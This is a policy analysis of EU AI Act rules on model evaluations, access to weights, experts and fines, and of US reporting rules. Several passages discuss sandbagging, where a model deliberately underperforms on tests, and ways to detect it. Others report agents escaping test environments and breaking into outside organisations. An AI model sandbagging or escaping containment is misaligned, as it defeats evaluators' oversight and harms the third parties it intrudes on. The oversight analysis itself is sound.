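BSA pointed out that Article 92 gives a power to evaluate, not to intervene, and feared that experts could alter how a live model behaves. However, changing a model's internal state is a way of examining it in white-box testing. For example, a tester might suppress one pattern of activity while the model works on a question to see whether the answer changes. The new phrase "during interaction with the model" suggests temporary changes of this kind, although the Commission may only have been correcting the grammar of the March version. Article 2 doesn't require testers to work on a separate copy, so a provider that serves millions of customers from the same system would want the access decision to require one.

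A developer often doesn't own the computers its model runs on. BSA gave the example of an open model running in thousands of places across the EU after its developer has stopped hosting it. It asked the Commission to limit the clause on hosting infrastructure to infrastructure that the provider owns or controls, and to approach other hosts directly. The clause did not change. Article 101 allows fines only for intentional or negligent conduct, so a provider threatened with a fine over infrastructure it doesn't control would presumably argue that it had not refused access intentionally or negligently.

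AI & Partners complained that tying the Commission's access to what a provider's employees have was "an inconsistent, provider-dependent standard". A company that lets hundreds of engineers work with its unreleased models would have to give the Commission more access than a company with strict internal permissions. The criticism is fair, and a provider could also reduce the Commission's access by tightening its own rules. The July wording reduces the problem by widening the Commission's access, which is the opposite of what industry wanted. Since access "may include but is not limited to" what employees have, the Commission can ask for a version of the model that no employee currently uses. CCIA Europe had complained that the March list seemed to be non-exhaustive, and the regulation now makes that explicit.

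### "Appropriate" instead of "necessary"

The commenters came closest to getting a shared request adopted when they asked for access to be tied to the purpose of the evaluation. AI & Partners wanted access to be "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives". BSA and the Actuarial Association of Europe used almost the same words, and CCIA Europe wanted the regulation to reflect Article 78(2) of the Act, which allows authorities to request only strictly necessary data. The Commission then added a sentence under which access "shall be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation".

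The new sentence addresses the same complaint in similar words but uses a weaker adjective than "necessary". If the Commission requests a model's weights, it only has to show that they suit the aim of the test, even if API access would be enough.

Providers can still cite stronger wording in other provisions. Article 2(4) requires them to give access to all the elements "necessary to achieve" the purposes of an evaluation, which implies that they may withhold the rest, and Article 78(2) of the Act continues to apply regardless of what the regulation omits. Industry therefore lost less than the change in wording suggests, though a provider now has to base its objection on several provisions instead of one.

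The trade associations were less successful on procedure. BSA wanted to require the AI Office to hold a structured dialogue with a provider before any access request, because the dialogue might show that existing documents already answer the Office's questions. The Commission left it optional. Citing the right to an effective remedy in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, AI & Partners objected that providers could not contest the terms of access before complying. Article 2 still gives them no way to do so. CCIA Europe wanted Article 2 to repeat the required contents of an access request, including the deadline. It got a small part of this, as the July text mentions a time limit.

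The new technical minimums help the Commission because a provider could otherwise formally comply with a request while supplying an interface too slow to be useful. A decision may now set requirements for performance, latency (the delay before each reply) and throughput (the number of requests the system handles in a given time). A hypothetical test of hacking ability with 50,000 attempts of 20 steps each would need a million calls to the model. This would take 69 days at ten calls a minute, but under 17 hours at 1,000 a minute. The ban on constraints that "materially impede" an evaluation should cover obstacles that a speed requirement misses, such as automatic account lockouts after too many suspicious prompts.

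### The security case against sharing weights

BSA's longest objection to the draft concerned access to model weights. Once someone has copied a model's weights, the developer cannot retrieve the copy. BSA cited a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, which counted 38 ways of attacking weights and described weights as targets for states and organised crime. BSA added that regulators increasingly expect developers to keep weights under strict control, which is hard to combine with a duty to give outsiders access.

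The reply to the security argument is that outside experts can have access to weights without a copy leaving the developer's premises, through the on-site testing and special interfaces that Charnock and colleagues proposed. BSA suggested a similar idea, "secure execution environments that preserve developer custody", so the two sides may disagree less about safe testing than about what the law should guarantee. The Commission can make developer custody a condition of an access decision, but the regulation doesn't require this, so developers have to trust that it will. The security argument has little force for open-weight models, since their developers have already published the weights.

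BSA also warned that if the EU can compel access to weights, governments with weaker security, weaker courts or hostile aims may demand the same. Careful handling by the EU would not protect developers from those demands. Such governments could make them without an EU precedent, but the precedent would make them look more respectable, and I don't see a safeguard in Articles 2 to 4 that could prevent this.

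BSA argued less convincingly that weights give testers more than an assessment requires, such as the ability to train the model further. Assessing some risks requires further training. A thief could retrain a stolen model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and an evaluator has to do the same to find out how much harm the retrained model could do. BSA also asked the Commission to stay within the terms of the Code of Practice, which do not require providers to give evaluators the weights. But the Code covers what a provider gives to testers it has admitted itself, and a regulator investigating a provider it no longer trusts may need more.

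### What an API test can miss

Uuk based the case for deeper access on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. If a model sandbagged a test of biological knowledge, for example, its low score would be misleading, and adding more questions of the same kind would not correct it. He quoted the evaluation organisation METR, which wrote that the setup for its early test of OpenAI's o3 model was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". METR also had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results. Uuk concluded that METR could not have detected deliberate underperformance without seeing the model's internal reasoning.

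This example supports a weaker conclusion than the one he drew. A provider can share a model's written reasoning through an API, so METR's difficulty is a reason to improve the API but not yet a reason to give testers the weights. Access to the weights would not expose sandbagging by itself either, because testers would still need a method for detecting it.

Deeper access allows some useful checks for sandbagging. For example, an evaluator can briefly train the model on the tested task and become suspicious if its score rises far more than so little training should allow. A developer could also allow this training through a special interface, without handing over the weights. The risk of sandbagging is therefore a strong reason not to rely on the ordinary customer interface, but a weaker reason to demand direct access to weights in every case.

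The possibility of sandbagging is also a reason to doubt CCIA Europe's proposal to allow deeper access only after shallower methods had proved insufficient. If a model deliberately underperformed in an API test without being detected, the results would look reassuring and the Commission would have no apparent reason to seek deeper access. A fixed sequence would therefore fail in the cases where deeper access matters most. The adopted wording avoids this by letting the Commission choose the depth of access that suits the test, but providers cannot predict what they will have to open.

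The Actuarial Association of Europe recommended using explainable AI, a family of methods for showing why a model produced a given output, to examine models without full disclosure of proprietary information. It also asked for guidance on using these methods. Articles 2 to 4 do not mention them, but the Commission could name them among the tools in an access decision.

### Switching off the provider's logs

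Uuk supported the power over logging because a provider's logs of an evaluation would reveal the Commission's test questions, and the provider could adapt the model to them.

Both trade associations asked the Commission to drop the power altogether. BSA argued that a provider without logs cannot verify that testers used its source code and weights only for the stated purpose. CCIA Europe argued that switching off logs conflicts with the AI Act's requirement for adequate cybersecurity and could break rules that data protection authorities, cybersecurity agencies and financial regulators enforce. These objections are strongest when testers can also access the weights. If weights leaked during an unlogged evaluation, the developer might be unable to find out how, or to show that its own staff were not responsible.

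The Actuarial Association of Europe, which supported the regulation's aims and has no models to protect, worried that disabling the records could make it harder for the Commission to prove which steps its testers took. Inspectors normally want an audit trail, and the Commission may need one if it later acts against a provider based on a test.

The Commission kept the power but changed "disable and remove" to "disable". A provider can turn a disabled logging tool back on after the test, whereas removing it could mean taking it out of the system. The change was a small concession, well short of what the three associations wanted.

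All three had offered alternatives. BSA proposed a logging protocol agreed with the Commission, CCIA Europe proposed controlled test environments in which logging continues, and the actuaries wanted wording that keeps the evaluation confidential while preserving a trail. Providers may still be able to use these ideas, because the Commission can have logs disabled only "to the extent necessary" to protect the evaluation. If a provider offers encrypted records that only the Commission can open, the Commission will find it hard to explain why logging has to stop. But Article 2 does not require the Commission to keep its own record when the provider's logs are off.

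### Choosing the experts

The rules on experts matter because the Commission has few testers of its own. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put its evaluation unit at 36 people. Outside specialists in testing frontier models are also scarce, and many have worked for a developer, taken its funding or relied on it for access. Rules strict enough to stop people with such ties from evaluating a developer's models would also exclude some of the best candidates.

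Uuk accepted this difficulty but found the draft too loose. It only required the Commission to "take into account" an expert's ties to the industry, and its list of ties left out research funding, free computing access and seats on advisory boards. He compared the draft with the rules at two EU agencies, which both publish their experts' declarations of interests. The European Medicines Agency bars experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the preceding three years, and the European Food Safety Authority asks experts to declare their interests from the past five years.

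The July text requires each appointed expert to declare their interests under Article 10(3) of the 2025 regulation on the AI Act's scientific panel. Uuk had complained that the draft lacked such a requirement and cited Article 10 as the precedent. No other request about experts matches the July text so closely. But the Commission had written the 2025 rule itself, and an official or a member state could easily have proposed copying it without Uuk's comment.

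He had also asked for a rule on dismissing experts, and the regulation now lets the Commission end an appointment in three cases:

- a material change puts the expert's independence in serious doubt;
- the expert fails to protect confidential information adequately;
- a provider's observations "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria.

However, the Commission "may" act in these cases, whereas Uuk had proposed that it "shall". It also left out his proposal that experts who discover a conflict of interest should report it and withdraw while the Commission decides.

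The provider's right to submit observations corresponds to CCIA Europe's request that providers be able to object formally to an expert on grounds such as expertise or neutrality. CCIA Europe argued that a company may know about an expert's ties to a competitor, or about past litigation, when the Commission does not. Under the new Article 3(5), a provider can raise such concerns about an appointed expert, but the evaluation continues in the meantime and the article does not require a reply. The standard of proof for dismissing an expert is also very high, so a provider that shows an expert's neutrality is doubtful, but does not prove a lack of neutrality beyond dispute, will probably have to accept the expert.

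Because so few people are qualified, a provider with a veto could delay a test for months by rejecting each candidate in turn. The right to comment lets the provider give the Commission useful information without controlling the timetable.

The rule on dismissal refers to observations under "paragraph 4" that are actually in paragraph 5, which suggests that the Commission edited this article late. Paragraph 4 applies Article 78(2) of the AI Act to the experts. This addresses another complaint from CCIA Europe, which had written that the draft disregarded that provision's requirement for effective cybersecurity. Article 78(2) also requires the deletion of data that is no longer needed, which is close to the deletion rule the association had requested. The association had also wanted a strict, verified security requirement before any appointment. The Commission must now "assess" an expert's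 security arrangements, where the draft told it only to take them into account, and experts must maintain appropriate security protocols throughout their appointment.

The association also worried that one expert might test several competing providers and carry secrets between them. The Commission must now consider any earlier appointment of an expert to conduct evaluations on its behalf, possibly in response to this concern. This requirement fits awkwardly with Article 4, which allows a standing list of experts whom the Commission can appoint without a new selection procedure. Such a list makes repeat appointments likely, and testers gain much of their skill from repeated testing.

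CCIA Europe wanted experts to be chosen through open public procurement, with no direct appointments from the scientific panel, whose members can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. A panel member could help raise an alert about a model and then be appointed to test it, which creates a risk of prejudgment. The Commission kept direct appointments, presumably because panel members are already available when a risk is urgent. It could reduce the risk of prejudgment by choosing someone who took no part in the alert.

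The Actuarial Association of Europe and Uuk both asked for clearer standards of technical competence. The association meant competence in statistics and model validation, while Uuk wanted experience in adversarial testing. The regulation leaves the selection criteria to each call for experts, so the Commission can still adopt either suggestion without amending the regulation.

### Requests for longer tests, published findings and cooling-off periods

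Although Uuk obtained a declaration and a dismissal rule, the Commission did not adopt most of his other proposals on testing and experts.

| Request | What Articles 2 to 4 contain |
|---|---|
| Published summaries of findings, with trade secrets removed | No duty to publish |
| Evaluation periods that match a model's complexity and risk, with room to extend them | No minimum; the stated time limit concerns when a provider must give access |
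| Access to versions both with and without safety measures | Neither version named, though the open-ended list leaves room for both |
| Public declarations covering three years and close family | A declaration, but no duty to publish it |
| From August 2028, automatic exclusion for conflicts of interest in the previous 12 months | Past contracts remain one factor to consider |
| A 12-month ban on joining a provider after an appointment | No ban |

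He had tried to adapt the independence rules to the shortage of experts. Until August 2028, people could have moved straight from a developer into evaluation work, and stricter rules on past ties would have followed once the field had grown. The ban on joining a provider afterwards would have applied from the start, because an evaluator who hopes for a job with a developer has a reason to be lenient. The Commission's version is simpler and gives the Commission more freedom, but it doesn't address that incentive.

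The lack of published findings may matter most to outsiders such as researchers and the European Parliament, who will struggle to judge whether the Commission's tests are any good. Full publication could reveal test questions or dangerous methods, which is a reason to cut such details from a summary but does not justify keeping the whole result secret.

Several of these ideas have since reappeared in the AI Office's work on evaluators that developers engage under the Code. On 15 July 2026, five days before the Commission adopted the regulation, the Office and experts from 19 organisations discussed a proposed system for scoring these evaluators. The system would cover their qualifications and their independence from the provider, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

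The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, announced a further workshop for January 2027 on "embedded" evaluations, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's models, systems, staff and documents for an extended period. The Office is asking how long this access should last, what evaluators should be free to publish, and whether they need cooling-off periods. The call does not mention the experts the Commission appoints under Article 92, and any answers would bind those experts only if the Commission wrote them into its calls for experts or its access decisions.

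## The EU's 2026 rules on interim measures, deadlines and fines

Even when an evaluation shows that a provider has broken the AI Act, the Commission can't impose a fine until the provider has seen the evidence and had a chance to answer it. Articles 5 to 14 of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 govern that procedure. They also let the Commission order a model off the market before opening a case, though industry disputes the Commission's authority to give itself this power.

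### From suspicion to fine

The Commission can request information and test a model before it opens formal proceedings, so a large part of an investigation may be over by the time they open. Suppose a company called Larkfield has a yearly turnover of €2 billion and sells a model with systemic risk. The Commission suspects that Larkfield released the model without properly assessing whether it could help with cyber-attacks.

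| Date | What happens | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Larkfield releases the model | The suspected breach begins |
| 3 May 2027 | The Commission requests information | Larkfield must answer by the date the Commission sets |
| 14 June 2027 | The Commission finds the answers insufficient and demands access for an evaluation | Larkfield must open the model within the time limit in the decision |
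| 30 September 2027 | Larkfield completes a proper assessment | The breach ends, and the Commission has five years to impose a fine |
| 15 November 2027 | The Commission opens proceedings | The five years start again |
| 17 January 2028 | The Commission sends its preliminary findings | Larkfield can ask to see the file, and the five years start again |
| 7 February 2028 | Earliest possible deadline for a written reply | The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late |
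| 5 June 2028 | The Commission imposes a fine | The maximum is €60 million |
| August 2028 | The decision becomes final if Larkfield doesn't appeal | The Commission has five years to collect |

The maximum is €60 million because 3% of Larkfield's turnover is more than the alternative ceiling of €15 million. For a developer with a turnover of €200 million, 3% would be €6 million, so the maximum would be €15 million, or 7.5% of turnover. The two ceilings are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the maximum stays at €15 million, so it is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies.

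Larkfield would gain little by waiting for time to run out. Each investigative step restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years after the breach ended. Here that limit is 30 September 2037, extended by any time a Commission decision spends before the EU's Court of Justice. CCIA Europe (2026) wanted each step to pause the period instead of restarting it, and asked for the ten-year limit to be absolute. The Commission made neither change. Uuk had supported the draft periods as consistent with the EU's competition law and its laws on digital platforms.

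If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the case by a decision. If the case began with a complaint from a downstream provider (a business that builds products on another company's model), the Commission must first hear that provider's views. CCIA Europe wanted this to be optional. Uuk supported the duty and asked the Commission to keep complainants' identities confidential, because a developer could retaliate by raising prices or cutting off access. The regulation has no explicit rule on this, but according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office promises confidentiality to people who use its complaint channels.

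### Three weeks to reply

The table compares the draft, as PPC Land and the trade associations described it, with what CCIA Europe and BSA requested and what the Commission adopted.

| Part | Draft, March 2026 | Industry request | Regulation, July 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to reply (Art. 7) | 14 days | Four weeks, or up to two months in complex cases | 21 days | Softened |
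| Length of the reply (Annex) | 50 pages | A waiver for complex cases | 50 pages | Survived |
| Form of the defence (Art. 7) | Written only | An oral hearing and an independent arbiter | Written only | Survived |
| Objecting to disclosure of confidential material (Art. 9) | One week | Extensions for large or complex disclosures | One week | Survived |
| Reopening a closed case (Art. 6) | "at any time" | Only for significant new evidence | By decision, on an open list of grounds | Softened slightly |
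| Sharing real-time data (Art. 14) | Commission sets the methods | Delete the clause or consult the provider | Commission may first invite proposals | Softened slightly |
| Time limit for imposing fines (Art. 10) | Five years, restarting after each step | A pause instead of a restart | Unchanged | Survived |
| Interim measures (Art. 5) | Available before proceedings open | Delete | Unchanged | Survived |

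The clearest concession is the extra week to reply, which raised the minimum from 14 days to 21. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) had drawn providers' attention to the 14-day minimum. CCIA Europe called it disproportionately tight for such complex technology and said four weeks would match EU competition law. The Commission chose the midpoint, which looks like a compromise with CCIA Europe, although member states may also have asked for more time. The regulation gives no reason for the number.

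Three weeks is still short, because the deadline keeps running while the provider studies the Commission's file. The provider receives the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings, with other companies' secrets blacked out. Normally, only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the provider has named in advance can read the full file, and they may not show it to the engineers who built the model. The provider can request an extension before the deadline, and the Commission will consider whether the delay would harm the investigation.

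CCIA Europe wanted narrower access to the file because it may contain source code and trade secrets. This reflects its members' mixed interests, since a company benefits from seeing the whole file when it is accused of a breach, but from secrecy when its documents end up in a rival's case. A company that claims confidentiality still has only a week to object when the Commission plans to disclose its material, though the objection can probably be brief. If the Commission wants to disclose the material anyway, it must adopt a reasoned decision and wait at least another week.

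The 50-page limit leaves room for close to 40,000 words, since each page can hold up to 4,700 characters. Annexes that only supply evidence don't count toward the limit.

BSA raised a more serious problem, arguing that written submissions alone may not be enough in disputes over a model's design, training and risks. It asked for the oral hearing and independent arbiter that companies have in EU competition cases. At a hearing, engineers could correct misunderstandings immediately. An arbiter could settle disputes over deadlines and access to the file, which the Commission now decides in cases it brings itself. The Court of Justice can review a fine, but only after the provider has had to defend itself under those decisions.

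The change to the reopening rule is mostly in its wording. The European Commission deleted "at any time", but closing a case still "shall not prevent" the Commission from reopening it. The grounds for reopening include a provider breaking its commitments or supplying misleading information, or a significant change in the model's systemic risks. The rule introduces these grounds with "including", so the Commission can also reopen a case for other reasons. The Commission may now also invite providers to propose methods for real-time data, but it does not have to.

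### The power to order a model off the market

Under Article 5(3), the Commission can order interim measures against a provider before it opens proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and a breach must appear likely on a first look at the evidence (a prima facie breach). The measures can include keeping the model off the market. Digital Watch and PPC Land reported almost identical wording in the draft, so the power remained despite a direct request to delete it.

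CCIA Europe's main objection was that EU law allows interim measures only against AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots, and not against the models underneath them. The association based this on the AI Act and the Market Surveillance Regulation, the EU's general law on product checks. An implementing act can only fill in the details of its parent law. The association also warned that blocking one model could disrupt many products built on it, and that an order might be unworkable for an open-source model.

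The Commission's best reply is probably that Article 93 of the Act already lets it ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. On this view, Article 5(3) only makes an existing power faster to use. A request is also closer to an order than it sounds, since a provider that ignores one risks a fine.

But the regulation's specific legal bases are not Article 93 but Article 92(6), which covers detailed rules for evaluations, and Article 101(6), which covers the arrangements and safeguards for proceedings that may end in a fine. A market ban that comes before those proceedings fits poorly under either. The recitals add little support, because they mention only the possibility of investigating and "request[ing] measures" beforehand. Legislators wrote the power to order interim measures into the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which suggests that they do not regard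 it as a procedural detail for the Commission to add later.

Uuk defended the power on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, mainly by arguing that it was needed. He said that the precautionary principle supports swift action against serious risks, that credible product safety law depends on it, and that a failure in one model can spread quickly to the businesses and people who use it. These are good reasons for legislators to create an interim power, but they don't show that legislators authorized the Commission to create one by implementing act.

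He also asked for confirmation that interim measures can cover models already on sale, because the text refers to "preventing" a model from being made available. The word "including" in the text allows that reading. He wanted the measures to be available after proceedings open as well, because an investigation can take a long time. In the Larkfield example, the Commission could not issue an order under Article 5(3) over a danger that emerged in December 2027, even though the case was still open. The limit stayed, although it is hard to see why opening a case should reduce the Commission's emergency powers.

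On the text alone, CCIA Europe has the stronger case, and a court could well strike down Article 5(3) while leaving the rest of the regulation in place. The normal two-month period for challenging the regulation directly has passed, but a provider that received an order could challenge that order and argue in the same case that Article 5(3) is invalid. Judges might avoid deciding whether Article 5(3) is valid by finding that the Commission had too little evidence or failed to hear the provider.

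Article 5(3) has no hearing rule, which is an avoidable weakness. As a fallback, CCIA Europe asked for the rules to include the right to be heard from Article 18(3) of the Market Surveillance Regulation and to require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk. Article 18(3) lets an authority act first in an urgent case if it hears the company as soon as possible afterwards. Adding this right would have taken the Commission little time and made an order easier to defend. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes a general right to be heard, so the Commission can't skip the hearing altogether just because Article 5(3) doesn't mention one.

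If a court did annul the power, the Commission would still have Article 93, but it would act more slowly against a provider that refuses to cooperate. It could fine that provider for ignoring a request, but only after sending preliminary findings and waiting for a reply, and the model could stay on sale in the meantime. Even an interim order may not solve this problem, because Article 101 allows fines for ignoring measures requested under Article 93 but doesn't mention interim orders. A provider might therefore contest a fine for disobeying one.

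Regulators often use daily penalties to make a company obey. Uuk pointed out that the Act and the draft both referred to such "periodic penalty payments" without setting grounds, a procedure or a maximum. The July regulation still mentions them in its limitation rules but sets none of these.

### What the Digital Omnibus added

That same summer, EU legislators did provide for daily penalties in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act, but only for AI systems. The Commission proposed the package in November 2025, and the AI Office's new powers began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

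The text adopted by Parliament and the Council of the European Union (2026) makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems built on a model developed by the system's provider or another company in the same group. This would usually include a developer's own chatbot. The Office also supervises AI in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise the exceptions, which include certain systems for law enforcement and the courts.

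For these systems, the AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and seal its offices during an inspection. It can order the company to explain how a system works. Daily penalties can reach 5% of average daily income or turnover, which would be about €274,000 a day for a company of Larkfield's size.

The Omnibus did not amend Articles 91 to 93, so none of these inspection powers applies to models themselves. The AI Office could inspect a developer's offices over a suspected breach involving its chatbot, but it would have to request access under Article 92 to test the underlying model. It may be able to use what it learns about the chatbot in a case about the model, because the Omnibus limits the use of that information to the purposes of the AI Act as a whole. The inspection would still have to start from a suspected breach of the rules on systems.

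The Omnibus gives operators of AI systems the hearing rights in Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, which CCIA Europe had sought for model providers. When legislators amended the Act, they strengthened the AI Office's powers over systems but added no interim power over models. This supports CCIA Europe's reading in the dispute over interim measures, although the Commission could answer that the Omnibus was meant to fix the supervision of systems and that Article 93 already dealt with models.

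Member states limited the new powers during the negotiations. An early compromise text required the AI Office to open proceedings whenever it had a reasonable suspicion, but a later version made this optional, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*. The final text kept that discretion and another limit, which is that a company need not answer a "simple request" for information, though it can be fined for a misleading answer. The AI Office must adopt a formal decision to compel an answer.

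These limits help companies, but the record links them to governments. The April comments from CCIA Europe and BSA were about the implementing regulation, so they are not evidence that either association obtained these changes to the Omnibus.

### First requests, and the research exemption

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the Commission's first choice, with formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. The Commission has followed that order with the largest developers. BlockPort's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access* reports that OpenAI proactively offered access, while talks with Anthropic had not reached a stage where a Commission spokesman would speculate about access. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI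 Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said such access would become mandatory where necessary from August.

The first formal requests for information went to more than 30 companies, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). One question was whether developers run their models in environments the models can't escape. On 9 October, the Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page.

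The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed two such incidents. An OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. Stanciuc reported that the Commission wanted to know whether any victims were in the EU. In December, with formal investigations reportedly close, a spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information". The Commission had therefore not yet issued an interim order or compelled an evaluation in either case.

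The main legal obstacle is the research exclusion in the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model. Some lawyers argue that this exclusion covers laboratory testing. If they are right, an agent's escape during a test would not in itself break the Act's rules on models, however much damage the escape caused.

People familiar with the planned investigations suggested a way around this to Bloomberg, whose report Stanciuc relayed: the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act gives this theory some support. The European Commission expects a developer to notify it once the developer knows that an unfinished model will be among the most advanced, so at least one duty starts before release. Article 55 also requires developers of such models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the models' development. These duties would make little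 sense if every unreleased model fell outside the Act. Still, a court would have to reconcile them with a definition that expressly excludes research models.

If an agent ran on a model that was already on sale, the exclusion's wording would not cover it. Timing could help the companies, since OpenAI disclosed its incident in July and the power to impose fines began only on 2 August. OpenAI could argue that the Commission can't fine it for earlier conduct, but the Commission could answer that any weakness in OpenAI's risk management continued after that date.

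## The US federal reporting rule of 2024 and the turn to voluntary testing

No American statute gives a federal agency the kind of testing power that Article 92 of the AI Act gives the European Commission. The Commerce Department came closest in September 2024, when it proposed requiring developers to report their own test results, but it never finalised the rule. Federal agencies have since relied on developers' consent to test models. Congress spent much of 2026 arguing over whether to require more and whether to stop the states from doing so.

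### What the rule would have required

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as large general-purpose models that could pose a serious security risk, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent these companies a mandatory survey in January 2024. On 11 September, BIS published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have made the survey an ongoing requirement.

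BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information on whether American industry can supply the national defence. BIS reasoned that makers of military equipment already used AI, so the government had to know which models existed, how reliable they were and how well developers protected them. It also wanted warning of models that could help a hostile state or a terrorist group build weapons.

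That last step was the weakest part of the legal case. The supply of good models from American companies is plainly a matter of industrial capacity, but whether one of those models could help someone spread a disease is mainly a question about public safety. BIS tied that question to the Act by saying that the answer might call for investment in the defence industry. A company could have challenged that link in court, though BIS would have had a decent reply, since the Act counts homeland security as national defence and covers any information "necessary or appropriate" to administer it.

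A company would have had to notify BIS if it was carrying out, or planned within six months, a training run of more than 10^26 operations. Anyone acquiring a computing cluster with fast internal connections and a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations per second would also have had to report it. A cluster at that limit, running at full speed, would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days, so the cluster reports would have shown who was able to train a covered model. BIS thought that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months' work for one employee.

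The notification was only an email, due every quarter. BIS would then send questions, which the company had 30 days to answer. It had 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify one. The questions had to cover:

- current and planned training, and how the company protected it from attack;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave or show dangerous abilities, and what the company did about them;
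- anything else bearing on safety, reliability or national security.

The rule would have let BIS obtain test results but not access the models, so BIS could not have tested them itself. It also didn't require companies to test anything, so a developer that had done little red-teaming would have had little to report. The power resembled the information requests in Article 91 of the EU AI Act more than the evaluations in Article 92. The Defense Production Act goes further and also lets the government inspect "premises or property". BIS might have tried to base an access provision on those words, but it didn't propose one.

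The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) warned clients that the government could prosecute a company that failed to report and compel it to produce the information. The Act's maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but a prison term would concern its executives.

### What commenters asked for

BIS took comments until 11 October 2024. It asked in particular about the quarterly schedule, the thresholds, and how to collect and store the sensitive data.

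The Computer & Communications Industry Association was friendlier to this rule than its European arm later was to the Commission's access powers, which it called "unlimited". *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) presented its suggestions as support for BIS's efforts to make sure these models operate safely and reliably. One likely reason for the difference is that submitting a written report reveals much less than giving an outsider access to the weights. BIS had also promised confidentiality under the Defense Production Act, which forbids publication unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defence.

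The threshold drew a more basic objection. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, criticised the use of computing thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Its parent organisation, ITIF, wanted BIS to use thresholds based on a model's performance and to update them as capabilities and risks changed. It pointed out that the US AI Safety Institute, in the same department, had just published draft guidelines that judged risk by capability. (Since the two bodies are so closely linked, their comments are better counted as one voice than two.)

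ITIF was right that compute is a crude measure of danger, but BIS wanted reports of training runs up to six months before they began, when there would be no model to test. A performance threshold also requires someone to run the tests before anyone knows whether the rule applies. A developer that ran them would be deciding whether it had to report, and the government would need access to models to run them, which this rule didn't provide.

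Safety organisations wanted more information and faster reporting. The Future of Life Institute (2024) asked for quarterly reports to include an up-to-date overview of safety and security practices, and for companies to disclose unforeseen behaviour within a week of discovering it. The second request addressed a gap in the proposed schedule. If a developer noticed on 20 April that its model could evade a safeguard, its next notification would not be due until 15 July, and its answers to the bureau's questions would be due perhaps a month after that. Under the institute's proposal, the developer would have had to disclose the behaviour by 27 April.

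Another weakness of the quarterly schedule was that it was not tied to release dates. If a company trained and released a model between two notifications, BIS might not have received the red-team results until customers were already using the model.

In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), the institute also asked for a registry of advanced chips and a confidential channel for employees of the companies covered. The channel would have mattered more under this rule than under a testing regime, because BIS could not check a developer's account against the model itself. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, made five recommendations for strengthening the reports. It argued that the government needed the information to prepare for threats because capabilities were improving so fast.

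### The election and the end of the rule

The rule was still a proposal in mid-November 2024, according to the legislation tracker AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. BIS never finalised the rule, so this report counts it as dropped.

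The election decided the proposed rule's fate. The Republican platform of July 2024 had already promised to repeal Biden's order, two months before BIS published the proposal and three months before the comment period closed. Revoking the order removed the instruction to collect reports but left the Defense Production Act in place, so the new administration could have kept the rule under that law had it wanted to.

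BIS published no response to the comments, so nobody can say which requests it would have accepted. At most, the comments may have delayed the bureau. It had 101 days between the comment deadline and the inauguration, which is little time to finish a federal rule on a new subject even without objections. Companies may have pressed for repeal through the campaign, but that would be lobbying outside the docket.

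### The AI Action Plan and the renamed institute

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The reporting rule would not have given the government this access. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier developers.

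In February 2025 the White House asked for comments on a planned AI Action Plan and received more than 10,000. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership between companies and the government, perhaps by "reimagining" the institute as a single point of contact for companies. Participants would get relief from state rules on frontier models in return. Google also wanted federal law to override state rules on frontier development. Anthropic asked the government to preserve the institute and build up its capacity to test models for national security risks.

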